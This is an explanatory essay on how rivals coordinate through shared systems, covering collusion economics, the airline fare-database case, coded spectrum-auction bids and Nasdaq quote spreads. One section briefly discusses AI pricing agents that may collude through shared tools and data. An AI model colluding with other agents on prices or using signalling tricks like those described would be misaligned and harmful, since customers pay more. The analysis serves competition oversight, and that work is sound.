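# Coordination through shared industry infrastructure, from fare databases to agent tool registries

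## How rivals come to share a system, and what coordination requires

Shared infrastructure is a technical system that several independent parties, often competitors, use to do their own business. Airlines file fares in a common database, lenders report on their borrowers to a credit bureau, securities dealers post quotes on one screen, and landlords license the same program to set rents. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools over many steps to reach a goal, have begun to share similar systems.

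Competition authorities watch shared systems because these systems can change how their users treat one another. Parties coordinate when they adjust to one another so that the outcome differs from what each would choose independently. Much coordination is useful. Banks that agree on one message format, for example, can pay each other faster. Coordination becomes collusion when the participants benefit at the expense of those they should be competing for or answering to. In a market, this usually means that customers pay more. Some shared systems have helped rivals collude or shut out newcomers, while others, sometimes using fairly similar technology, have made markets more competitive.

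### Why competitors share a system

Rivals often share a system to cut costs. If 20 sellers each send their current prices directly to 50 distributors, the industry has to maintain 1,000 connections, but with one central feed it maintains only 70. Banks that pool their files make fewer bad loans, because a bank that sees only its own files can't tell which applicants have defaulted elsewhere. The European Commission, in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, adds that a shared customer database can help new lenders enter the market, since they have no files of their own. Marketplaces bring rivals together because buyers and sellers each go where they can find the most of the other. Trade then gathers in one place, and a firm that dislikes the rules there may have nowhere else to trade.

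The gain in efficiency and the risk of collusion tend to come from the same feature. With a complete and current price list, buyers can find the cheapest seller and rival sellers can see a price cut as soon as it happens. A credit file that covers the whole market protects its members best but also puts lenders without access at the greatest disadvantage. A designer can't remove the feature without losing the benefit, but can vary who sees the information, in how much detail and how soon. The European Commission worries most about exchanges of current data that make the market more transparent for competitors than for consumers.

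### Three tasks

A group of sellers earns the most in total if they all charge what a monopolist would. But each seller can earn still more by undercutting the others while they hold their prices. Such a price cut is a deviation, a departure from coordinated conduct that earns the seller more if the others don't respond. To coordinate, sellers must therefore be able to find terms that all of them accept, detect deviations from those terms, and punish the deviations or credibly threaten to, as the US Department of Justice described in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994).

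Agreeing on terms is hard. The economist George Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, pointed out that buyers differ in the size and urgency of their purchases even when the product is uniform, so a profitable cartel usually needs a structure of prices rather than a single price. Sellers with different costs will also want different prices. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, note that economic theory can identify which collusive outcomes would last but explains little about how an industry arrives at one of them. Rivals who all want to avoid a price war may still disagree about whether a Christmas promotion would start one.

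Stigler's main subject was how colluding sellers detect cheating. He assumed that sellers wish to collude and asked why they so often fail. His answer was that agreements are hard to police. Any member who can cut prices secretly will profit from doing so. If the others notice only slowly and incompletely, the group has to keep its prices close to the competitive level, so that cheating is hardly worth the trouble.

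A seller notices a rival's secret price cuts mostly by losing customers, but customers also leave for ordinary reasons, so the seller has to tell cheating from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to judging whether a die is loaded. If chance would give 15 losses in 50 rounds, 20 losses prove little, but 400 in 1,000 are much stronger evidence. Stigler worked out how much business a price cutter could take from one rival before the rival became suspicious. With five sellers and customers who stay with their supplier 95 per cent of the time, the figure was 11.4 per cent of a seller's average sales in a market with 20 buyers, but only 1.9 per cent in a market with 400, because more buyers give the rival more observations. Secret discounts are also harder to hide when there are many of them. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each one,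 100 discounts give a 63 per cent chance that at least one is discovered. Stigler thought the ideal way to detect price cuts was to open sealed bids in public and read out every bidder's name and price, a practice governments had adopted for their own purchasing.

Punishment can simply be a return to ordinary competition, though sellers have gone further. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with one targeted line. For a threat to work, the loss it imposes must exceed the gain from cheating, and carrying it out after someone cheats must be in the other firms' own interest.

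### How much a delay in detection matters

A small example shows how detection and punishment work together. Two sellers offer the same product, and each earns 50 per period while they collude. If one slightly undercuts the other, it takes the whole market and earns 100 per period until its rival detects the cut and responds. After that, they compete and both earn nothing.

Whether the cut pays depends on how much the seller values future profit. Economists express this as a discount factor, d, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. With d = 0.9, a profit of 100 is worth 90 now if it arrives next period and 81 if it arrives the period after. If only interest matters, d equals 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period. A chance that the market will soon disappear also lowers d.

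A seller who colludes for ever expects

50 + 50d + 50d² + … = 50/(1 − d).

If detection takes k periods, a seller who cuts its price expects

100 + 100d + … + 100dᵏ⁻¹ = 100(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d).

Collusion holds when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ 1/2. With d = 0.7, for instance, colluding is worth about 167. Cutting is worth 100 if the rival responds after one period and about 253 if it takes four, so the same seller stays loyal in the one case and cheats in the other. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same threshold for sellers who can change their prices only every so many periods. They also show that with n sellers the 1/2 becomes 1 − 1/n when the response comes after one period, because each colluder now has a smaller share to lose and a larger one to gain. Putting the two results together gives these minimum discount factors:

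| Periods until rivals respond (k) | Two sellers | Five sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A faster shared data feed lowers k. If the period is a week and sellers learn of each other's prices from a monthly report, k is about four and the two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.84. A daily feed lowers k to one and the required discount factor to 0.50, provided that the sellers can also change their own prices every week. The feed does little for firms tied to annual contracts. Because delay makes coordination harder, the age of data matters in competition law. In past cases the European Commission treated figures on individual firms as historical, and therefore harmless, once they were more than a year old. A large buyer can also make coordination harder by buying in bulk, as the US government has done with vaccines,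 because each contract is more tempting to win and the next chance to retaliate comes later.

The thresholds should not be taken literally. A discount factor of 0.84 per week corresponds to an interest rate of 19 per cent a week, and hardly any firm is that impatient. With d = 0.99, two sellers could collude despite a delay of up to 68 periods, so a faster feed would not change whether they could collude. For ten sellers, the limit would be 10 periods. Speed therefore probably matters most where collusion was already fragile because there are many sellers or newcomers may arrive.

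The example also assumes that detection, when it comes, is certain. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, dropped that assumption. In their model, each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, and demand varies at random. The firms settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output. Price wars happen even though no firm ever cheats. Every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price, but if the group didn't respond, cheating would become safe. Green and Porter concluded that recurrent price wars are poor evidence of a healthy market, since a working cartel can produce them too.

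Ivaldi and colleagues use a simpler version with two sellers, in which demand sometimes vanishes for a period and a seller without customers cannot tell whether its rival has undercut it. If demand vanishes with probability µ, the lowest discount factor that can sustain collusion, even with the threat of a permanent price war, is 1/(2(1 − µ)). This is 0.625 when µ is 0.2 and 0.83 when µ is 0.4, and collusion is impossible when µ is above one half. A feed that shows each seller the other's actual prices lets them distinguish a drop in demand from a price cut. This returns the threshold to 0.50 and prevents accidental price wars, which were the only times customers got lower prices.

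### Agreement, tacit collusion and facilitating practice

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the sellers ever spoke to each other. As a result, economic theory generally does not draw the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion that antitrust practice does, a point Davies and Olczak quote from the economist Joseph Harrington.

In the United States, a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, meaning the government need not prove that it caused harm. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court called tacit collusion, which firms sustain by watching and responding to one another without an agreement, "not in itself unlawful".

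US law is less settled on facilitating practices, which are practices or system features that make coordination easier without themselves being agreements on price. Where rivals have agreed to run a system in a certain way, a court can judge that agreement under the rule of reason, which weighs its harm against its benefits. The Department of Justice made a similar argument against the airlines' fare database, but the parties settled and no court ruled on it. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission listed practices that facilitate tacit coordination among those that may violate section 5 of the FTC Act, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The FTC Abandons the Rule of Reason*. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into possible replacements in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public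 input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC named algorithmic pricing and data sharing among the subjects on which firms might want advice.

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms replace competition with cooperation without quite reaching an agreement. A firm may adapt "intelligently" to what it sees its rivals do, so purely tacit collusion is lawful in the EU too. But it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that reveals its plans or influences theirs, if the object or effect is to distort competition. Under the European Commission's guidelines, even a one-way disclosure can be enough, including one made through input to a shared algorithmic tool. The law presumes that a firm that receives such information uses it, unless the firm publicly distances itself or reports the matter. An information exchange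 that facilitates collusion can therefore be illegal in its own right, although the firms may defend it by proving that customers gain enough from it.

### Five functions of a shared system

A shared system's effect on the three tasks depends on what it does for its users. Most of the known systems perform one or more of five functions.

Rivals can use a shared system to send each other messages. The Supreme Court thought tacit collusion difficult because firms must rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals", and a shared system can make those signals clear. Signals that firms can send without losing money are especially useful for finding terms to coordinate on. For example, a seller can propose an increase by posting a price at which nobody can yet buy, then withdraw it without losing a sale.

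A monitor shows participants what their rivals are doing, which shortens k in the example above and reduces the noise that Green and Porter studied. Whether it harms customers depends a good deal on whether they can see the same information.

A pooled record combines what each participant knows about third parties, usually customers. It ordinarily helps everyone with access make better decisions, though a detailed record may also show participants how much business the others are doing.

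Rivals have a common decision-maker when they let one supplier recommend or set their prices or other terms. They may then have no need to signal to each other. Such a supplier is a hub, meaning a shared supplier or operator through which competitors' information or decisions pass. The best-known example is a company whose rent-setting software many landlords follow.

The gatekeeper controls who gets in and how visible they are. The direct harm is exclusion, which the European Commission suggests remedying with access on fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. Exclusion also protects collusion among those inside. In another variant of the two-seller model, Ivaldi and colleagues assume that in any future period a newcomer enters with probability µ and wipes out all profit. The threshold for collusion becomes 1/(2 − µ), so a one-in-two chance of entry raises it from 0.50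 to 0.67. A gatekeeper that keeps newcomers out lowers the threshold again, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

### Agents and what they share

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as comparing products on the web and buying one. An agent consists of a trained model and the software that gives it basic functions. One model can run as many separate instances, each with its own user, history and set of tools, so two competing shops may well use the same model without knowing it.

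Agents act mainly by calling tools, commonly through an API (application programming interface), which is the set of calls that one program uses to work with another. For example, a weather service's API takes the name of a town and returns a forecast. A memory store is a record that an agent writes to and reads from in later steps or runs. When several agents share a memory store, a note left by one can change what another does later. A tool registry is a catalogue where agents or their developers find tools, with descriptions and connection details. An agent that looks only in the registry won't find tools that aren't listed there.

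Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" only for systems designed to shape how agents deal with the world, such as identity schemes and communication protocols, and they exclude basic equipment like memory. Shared infrastructure is a broader term that includes a memory store once agents from several independent parties use it, whatever its builders intended.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the economic theory of collusion to two AI pricing agents. Its model, built from the same elements of patience, detection and punishment, predicts that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent has poorer data, because that agent cannot reliably tell when the other has cut its price.

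## Messages sent through a price feed: the airline fare database

In December 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight large airlines and the company that ran their common fare database, accusing the airlines of using it to negotiate fares with one another without speaking. The airlines denied it and the case never went to trial, so most of what follows about their conduct is the government's account, though that account is detailed. The settlements changed how airlines could use the database, so an economist could later check whether fares fell.

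### How the database worked

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP, now ATPCO) collected and distributed fares for virtually every US airline. The airlines owned it jointly and some of them sat on its board, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992). Each airline sent ATP its fare changes at least once every weekday, and ATP passed them on to all the airlines and to the computer reservation systems that travel agents used to book tickets.

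Every fare had an amount, a fare code and a set of rules. The code named the type of fare, such as "F" for first class or "Y" for full coach, and the rules set conditions such as how far ahead a passenger had to buy. An airline could also attach up to two footnotes to a fare, mostly to give dates. The fare was supposed to go on sale on the first ticket date and end on the last ticket date, while travel dates limited when the passenger could fly. Each footnote had a short label such as "A" or "32", called a footnote designator. An airline could put the same label on fares on any number of routes.

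These fields had ordinary uses. Airlines need travel dates to charge less in the low season, and a last ticket date can show customers that a sale is about to end. Advance filing was left over from regulation, when airlines had to file fare changes early so that officials could review and reject them, as the Justice Department's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) explained in reply to a member of the public. By the late 1980s the dates were not binding, and an airline could postpone a first ticket date, bring it forward or withdraw the fare before anyone had bought it.

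Airlines and travel agents got their fares from the same source, but only the airlines had the tools to compare them across routes. The airlines ran the feed through programs that sorted every change on every route into daily reports, so an analyst could pull up all the fares on which a rival had used the label "32". A travel agent's screen showed one route at a time, usually for a particular flight on a particular day, and left out the footnote designators. An agent looking up Dallas to Chicago had no way to notice that a fare there had the same label and end date as a fare from Dallas to Atlanta. Agents also had little reason to look, since their job was to sell tickets at current fares.

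### Negotiating a fare increase

The first airline to raise its fares loses passengers until the others follow. Suppose it loses C in sales while it waits to see whether they will, then gains G if they do and goes back to the old fare if they don't. If p is the chance that they follow, leading the increase is profitable only when pG is greater than C. With a gain of $100,000 and a loss of $30,000 for a week's wait, the airline needs more than a 30 per cent chance of success. If it has to try several versions before the others accept one, the lost sales may exceed the gain from the increase.

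A first ticket date reduced C, the cost of signaling a fare increase, to zero, because the airline kept selling at the old fare while it waited for its rivals to respond. When signaling costs nothing, it makes sense to propose an increase even if it is unlikely to succeed, and to keep revising it.

According to the Justice Department, a negotiation went roughly as follows. Airline A filed higher fares on a group of routes with a first ticket date two weeks away, and put a last ticket date on the old fares. It gave all the new fares the same footnote designator to link them. A rival that agreed filed the same fares with the same date, while one that wanted a smaller increase or different routes filed its own version.

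Airlines also traded fare increases with one another. Each wanted higher fares at its own hubs, the airports through which it routed most of its connecting passengers, and might accept an increase it disliked elsewhere in exchange. If one airline held out, others might file low fares on that airline's most important routes and offer to remove them once it agreed. If the first ticket date was going to arrive before they had all agreed, the airlines postponed it. A Continental employee explained that they could delay the new fares "until we have the full cooperation of all participating . . . carriers". The increase took effect when all the significant competitors had filed the same fares for the same date.

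These promises were not binding, but an airline gained very little by breaking one, since its rivals would notice on the agreed day and could restore their old fares within a day or so.

The airlines used last ticket dates in much the same way to end a discount. An airline put an end date on its discount and waited for its rivals to put the same date on theirs.

### Dallas–Chicago and Dallas–Atlanta, April 1989

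In the government's best-documented example, American offered low fares in April 1989 on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, both of them its hubs. Delta noticed and offered the discount on all its flights between the two cities, because demand was weak on every one.

American then made three filings. It matched Delta by extending the discount to all its own Dallas–Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It filed the discount again, limited to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future. It also filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same footnote designator and last ticket date. The Justice Department interpreted the filings as an offer to withdraw the Dallas–Atlanta fares if Delta restricted its Dallas–Chicago discount.

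A Delta pricing employee noted the matching amounts and footnotes and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its discount and filed a new one limited to two flights. American then withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. A round trip between Dallas and Chicago became up to $138 more expensive for many travellers.

The labels are stronger evidence of a message than the fares are. Similar fares on two routes of similar length would prove little by themselves, and an airline may answer a price cut on one route with a cut on another. But American had no commercial reason to give fares to Chicago and Atlanta the same designator, which customers never saw. It also ended the Atlanta fares as soon as Delta gave way, which suggests that the last ticket date was meant for Delta.

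The episode also shows why an airline that cuts a fare to punish a rival needs to identify the cut as retaliation. With thousands of routes and constant fare changes, the rival may otherwise mistake it for an ordinary cut and respond with another. American used footnotes to show which of Delta's fares it was responding to and what would make it stop.

### The government's figures and the airlines' defence

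The government said it had identified over fifty such agreements, affecting hundreds of city pairs. It put a cost on one of them, which affected 400 markets. An economist estimated that passengers in 29 of those markets paid at least $11 million more than they otherwise would have. Scaling this to all 400 markets gives about $150 million, but the 29 may not be typical.

Investigators estimated that airlines overcharged passengers by up to $1.9 billion from 1988 to 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares*. The Justice Department (1992) described domestic air travel as a $40 billion industry. If that figure was annual sales, and sales were about the same in each of the five years, the alleged overcharge was roughly 1 per cent of what passengers spent. So the average effect was small even on the government's figures, though some travellers on some routes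 paid a great deal more.

The government also argued that ticket dates did little for customers. The dates were wrong 54 per cent of the time. In 28 per cent of cases a fare was still on sale 15 days or more after its last ticket date, and in 13 per cent the airline withdrew it early. These numbers are good evidence that travellers couldn't rely on the dates, but weaker evidence of an agreement, because an airline acting alone might also announce an increase and drop it when no other airline followed.

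The airlines admitted nothing, and the final judgment involved no finding against them. American's lawyer wrote that the company believed its pricing practices were legal and was settling to avoid the burden and expense of litigation. Travel Market Report recounted that in a later private suit, which also named ATPCO, airlines argued that two firms watching the same market may independently reach the same decision. Delta added that the Justice Department had long ago examined ATPCO's publication of fares and found it lawful. That overstates what the settlement established, although the settlement did not restrict the publication of current fares.

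The Justice Department brought a civil case rather than a criminal one partly because regulators had long required airlines to file fares in advance. That history would have made it much harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the airlines intended to fix prices. The department said it was confident it could meet the lower civil standard.

### What the decrees banned

United and USAir agreed to a consent decree, a court order that settles a government case on agreed terms, on the day the government sued. The court entered it in November 1993. The other six airlines and ATP accepted a nearly identical one in March 1994, which became final that August and ran for ten years. The main rules were these:

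| Rule | Purpose | What airlines could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Every fare must be on sale now, with no first ticket dates | To stop airlines floating increases at no cost | Sell tickets now for travel later, such as winter flights in summer |
| No last ticket dates | To stop airlines negotiating the end of discounts | Give an end date for a sale they had advertised to the public, or match a rival's sale on the same or a nearby route |
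| No other announcements of planned fares | To stop bargaining through press releases | Make general statements, for example that rising costs would push fares up |
| No tags visible to rivals, no empty footnotes and no two footnotes with the same content | To stop airlines linking fares on different routes | Use footnotes that held real information |
| Fare codes only for the class and conditions of a fare | To stop messages inside the code, such as a rival's initials | Use the industry's standard codes |
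| No fare intended solely as a message | To stop an airline posting a higher fare beside an identical cheaper one and waiting for others to copy it | Offer any fare that customers might really buy |
| ATP may not show airlines a change before it reaches the reservation systems, or more often than at least one of those systems updates | To stop a private exchange among airlines | Receive rivals' new fares once the public could see them too |

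The ban on first ticket dates had no exceptions, but the rule on last ticket dates had several because genuine sales have end dates. An airline that matched a rival's sale could extend the end date once without advertising, but only to match the rival again. Airlines could still communicate where necessary, for instance to set a joint fare for a trip on both airlines' flights.

Under the decree, airlines could still set their own fares, respond to each other's fares, and use any public information about rivals in doing so.

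The court received over 700 comments on the United and USAir version of the decree, most of them hostile. Travel agents, consumer groups and a committee of the House of Representatives argued that without ticket dates, customers would lose useful warnings of fare changes. In *United States v. Airline Tariff Pub. Co* (1993), Judge Harris thought both sides had a point and deferred to the government. He gave some weight to the fact that several airlines had followed most of the rules since early that year with little evidence of harm. The government received only one comment on the 1994 version, from a man who had used advance notice to wait for cheaper fares. It replied that he could still choose cheaper travel dates, and that fares filed for future sale had often never gone on sale at all.

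American would not sign until the Justice Department said how it would treat certain practices. American's lawyer described one of them roughly as follows. At noon on a Friday, airline A files a 10 per cent increase, and the higher fares are on sale by five o'clock. On Saturday, airline B files a 5 per cent increase on the same routes. On Sunday, both return to the old fares. The next Friday, A files a 5 per cent increase, B matches it on Saturday, and the increase stays.

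The Justice Department answered that the decree allowed this, even if it became a pattern, because customers could buy the fares and the airline that moved first risked losing sales for at least 24 hours. The practice still looks much like the negotiation that the government had sued over. The Department gave the same answer about cross-market cuts. In the lawyer's example, airline A offers a $101 fare on a route important to B, B responds with a $101 fare on a route important to A, and both then withdraw their fares. The Department added that it did not currently intend to challenge either practice under the antitrust laws.

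The decree therefore raised the cost of a message, but perhaps not by much. A week's wait costs $30,000 in the earlier example, but a quiet weekend might cost $3,000, and a 3 per cent chance of success would then justify trying. In 1994 the editor of a magazine on air fares complained to the Los Angeles Times that airlines were already raising fares at the weekend, when few people bought tickets, and dropping the increase by Monday if others had not followed. He wanted weekend increases banned.

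### Whether fares fell

Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, measured the case's effect on fares. She compared market segments that the case was more likely to affect with segments it was less likely to affect, and followed both through the investigation and the settlement. The comparison removes the effect of anything that moved all fares together, such as a change in fuel prices.

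Prices fell in response to the investigation and rose again after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Miller also looked at multimarket contact, or how often the same airlines compete on different routes. Airlines that compete on many routes can retaliate in more places, so contact should matter more to fares when they are colluding. The importance of contact declined and then recovered. She concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect on airline collusion".

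The fall in ticket sales helps rule out the innocent explanation that fares rose because more people wanted to fly, since sales should then have risen too. Higher costs or the departure of a competitor could still explain both the higher fares and the lower sales, if they affected these markets more than the others. This kind of comparison also can't entirely rule out that fares would have risen even further without the decrees.

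If Miller is right, fear of the investigators probably did more than the rules to hold fares down. Airlines under investigation had a reason to compete, or at least to look as if they were competing, and that reason weakened once they settled. The dates fit this reading. American, United and USAir had followed most of the new rules since early 1993, and all six remaining defendants had done so for more than a year when they settled in March 1994. The rules were therefore in practical effect for most of the period when one would expect them to hold fares down.

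Under the rules, airlines could still see every current fare and propose fare changes at weekends, and they still competed with each other on hundreds of routes. The Justice Department had said that some coordination was inevitable given the industry's structure, and that ATP's extra fields only made it more frequent and more successful. The same ban might have achieved more in a market with more sellers or slower price data.

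### Travel dates, cross-market cuts and "flashing"

Travel dates stayed legal because customers need them. In 1992, the Justice Department foresaw that airlines might use them in place of ticket dates. On August 6, 2004, four days before the decree was due to expire, the department accused American of doing so.

According to the Justice Department's *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause*, American published fares that passengers had to buy four days earlier than before, which amounts to a price increase. The fares had a future first travel date that was unrelated to any season, event or new service. Because the stricter terms didn't apply to current travel, American risked losing few passengers while it waited for other airlines to match them. When they didn't, it filed low fares at their hubs, some with the same meaningless travel dates in the footnotes. It also left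 some expensive fares in the system beside new, cheaper ones on identical terms.

American paid $3 million, including the cost of the investigation, and again admitted no wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) barred it from using travel dates to start or match a fare increase, or to start or extend a cross-market fare cut. American could still use them for seasons, holidays, special events and changes of service. The order did not ban cross-market cuts themselves. It expired in 2011 after seven years, and no decree from the case has been in force since.

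The government returned to the subject in 2023, when it sued to stop JetBlue from buying Spirit, a low-fare airline. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2023) describes a faster system, in which airlines can send fare changes through ATPCO four times each weekday and once a day on weekends. They still put the same fare code or footnote on fares in different markets. They can also file related changes as a batch with its own number, which rivals use to work out the purpose of a change.

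Cross-market cuts were common too. In February 2019 Spirit's analysts saw Southwest file a "massive" set of them against Delta. Delta cancelled over 5,000 low fares in Southwest's network, and Southwest then cancelled its cuts. Over six months in 2022, a Spirit manager noted at least 13 such episodes on Spirit's domestic nonstop routes alone. Spirit published many of its fares only on its own website. Rivals could copy those fares with software, but this took more work and gave them less information, which Spirit called "an advantage".

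An airline can also use the price itself as a label to show which fare it is responding to. View from the Wing's *How Airlines Collude To Raise Prices, Right In Front Of Regulators* quotes an example from a court decision on an earlier alliance between American and JetBlue. American was charging $139 for a last-minute ticket between Los Angeles and Boston, an important city for JetBlue. JetBlue responded by filing fares of exactly $139 on five routes to and from American's hubs. No rule about footnotes would have prevented this, because the signal was the fare amount, which every filed fare must include.

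The allegation that drew the most attention was "flashing", in which an airline files a fare change and quickly cancels it so that a rival notices. Air Freight News' *JetBlue-Spirit trial revives DOJ claim over air-fare collusion* reports two examples from February 2020. JetBlue allegedly flashed Southwest over a cheap fare from Boston to Baltimore. In an email about Boston–Philadelphia, where American was cheaper, JetBlue staff wrote that they would try to "flash American". Their manager denied that the team had meant to send a signal about prices, but in an earlier case he had said that pointing out a price difference "could be a reason" for adding a fare and cancelling it. If the allegation is true, flashing costs an airline almost as little as using a first ticket date, because the fare change lasts only a few hours.

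The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) agreed with the government that the airline industry is vulnerable to coordination, because prices are transparent and a few airlines meet in many markets. But it found the government's four examples involving JetBlue "unpersuasive", especially after several of JetBlue's pricing employees credibly testified that coordination was against company policy. The court still blocked JetBlue's merger with Spirit, mainly because passengers would have lost Spirit's low fares.

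More recently, *Reaching Colluding Altitude* (Modi, 2026) argues that pricing algorithms may help airlines collude by letting them exchange non-public fare data. ATPCO now sells its own pricing software, and 32 airlines have signed up for it, according to CAPA's *ATPCO expands Architect pricing automation solution to 32 airlines*. Neither the paper's argument nor the number of sign-ups shows that such software has raised fares.

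The US Government Accountability Office report *Airline Consolidation and Competition* finds that fares and market structure suggest competition has grown overall in the past two decades. View from the Wing argues that airlines can't be very good at colluding, because air fares have fallen in real terms over the long run. This evidence is a fair objection to any claim that signalling controls the market, but it does not settle whether fares on particular routes would be lower without signalling, because costs and competition change as well.

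### Messages in binding bids: the spectrum auctions

The first ticket dates suggest that, to send messages through fares, airlines had to be able to post a fare without selling at it. The US spectrum auctions of the 1990s are a harder case because every bid was binding, so a bidder who used a bid to send a message might have to buy the licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold many radio licences at once in successive rounds. Everyone could see who had bid what, and the auction stayed open until nobody wanted to raise any bid.

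In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2002), Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz studied an auction of mobile phone licences that ended in January 1997. Some bidders put the number of one licence in the last digits of a bid for another. In the best-known example, US West and McLeod were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that it had shown no interest in and that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester and won back the Iowa licences at higher prices, so US West did not have to pay for either of them.

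US West's bids carried a real financial risk. Had McLeod walked away, US West would have owed about $376,000 for two licences it may not have wanted. But the last three digits, which US West used to tell McLeod what the bids were about, added at most a few hundred dollars to each. American's 1989 cut to its Dallas–Atlanta fares worked the same way. Customers could buy the lower fares, so the cut was costly, but the footnote tying it to Chicago was free. A rule that every offer must be real stops low-cost proposals but not free labels on costly threats, so the airline decrees needed a separate ban on tags.

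Cramton and Schwartz found that only a small fraction of the bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids. Those bidders won more than 40 per cent of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for it. The signals may explain the lower prices, though these bidders may also have been better at picking licences that few others wanted.

The FCC responded by letting bidders choose only from a short list of preset amounts, which left no spare digits for messages. Doing the same to airlines would have meant regulating fares again. Bidders could still retaliate by bidding up a rival's licences and hoping the rival would guess why. To make that harder, Cramton and Schwartz suggested hiding bidders' identities, so that nobody would know whom to punish.

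## Watching rivals' prices: dealer quotes, order books and fuel databases

The airline decrees eliminated fares that served only as messages between airlines, but airlines could still use the database to monitor current fares. Customers can buy at the prices such a monitor shows, so any harm comes from who sees them and how soon. Regulators in several countries have tested this, sometimes unintentionally.

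### The Nasdaq screen

In the early 1990s, investors who wanted shares in Apple or Microsoft usually traded with dealers on Nasdaq, then the second-largest US stock market. Each dealer used a shared electronic screen to post a bid, the price at which it would buy, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. The dealer earned the difference, called the spread. The average stock had eleven dealers and some had more than fifty, according to a 1996 report by the SEC, the US securities regulator.

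A customer's cost depends on the best prices on the screen. Suppose dealer A bids $20 and asks $20.75, B bids $20.25 and asks $21, and C bids $20.50 and asks $21.25. Each dealer's spread is 75 cents, but a customer can buy at A's ask and sell at C's bid, which are 25 cents apart. This gap is called the inside spread.

An order book is a shared list of orders from everyone admitted to it. Each order shows the price its sender will accept, and a buy order and a sell order trade when their prices meet. Instinet, a private system for dealers and large investors, worked much like an order book and did not show who had placed an order. On Nasdaq's own screen, by contrast, only dealers could post prices, and rivals could see which dealer had posted each one.

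Nasdaq dealers had unusually little to gain from offering a better price. A dealer that received a small customer's order normally filled it at the inside price, even if another dealer had posted that price. Many dealers also paid brokers to send them orders. So a dealer that raised its bid might win few extra customers, while every other dealer in the stock had to pay its own customers the higher price.

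### The missing odd eighths

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks almost never posted prices ending in an odd eighth of a dollar, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, although most Nasdaq prices then moved in eighths. The remaining prices, in whole dollars, halves and quarters, differ by multiples of 25 cents, so the inside spread could not narrow to 12.5 cents.

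An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes therefore lost at least $250 to the spread, when the minimum could have been $125. On a $20 stock, that is 1.25 per cent of the investment instead of 0.625 per cent.

Christie and Schultz suspected tacit collusion but said they had no conclusive proof. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 1994 that the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran Nasdaq, had called the study "irresponsible" and said there were legitimate reasons for the wide spreads.

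Dealers reacted within a day or so of the press coverage. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average inside spreads fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day.

### The innocent explanations

Economists offered several explanations that did not involve collusion. One was that traders round prices to simplify bargaining. Traders do this in many markets, but the SEC found that the near-total absence of odd eighths on Nasdaq went well beyond ordinary rounding. The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally when they traded the same stocks on Instinet.

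Some stocks might also have cost more to deal in, perhaps because they were riskier, leaving their dealers with no use for fine price steps. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, tested this on 472 stocks that left Nasdaq for the New York or American stock exchange. If so, their spreads should have stayed wide after the move. Instead, spreads fell sharply for the stocks in which dealers had avoided odd eighths, and only slightly for the others. Barclay was a consultant to the investors who were suing the dealers, but the comparison is sensible regardless of who paid for it.

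Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed wide spreads to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer regardless of who quotes the best price. If better quotes don't attract orders, dealers have little reason to improve them, and spreads stay wide without any agreement. Barclay's test can't rule this out, because a stock that moves to an exchange also leaves Nasdaq's system of preferred dealers. But brokers did not suddenly change where they sent orders in May 1994, when spreads in some of the largest stocks nearly halved.

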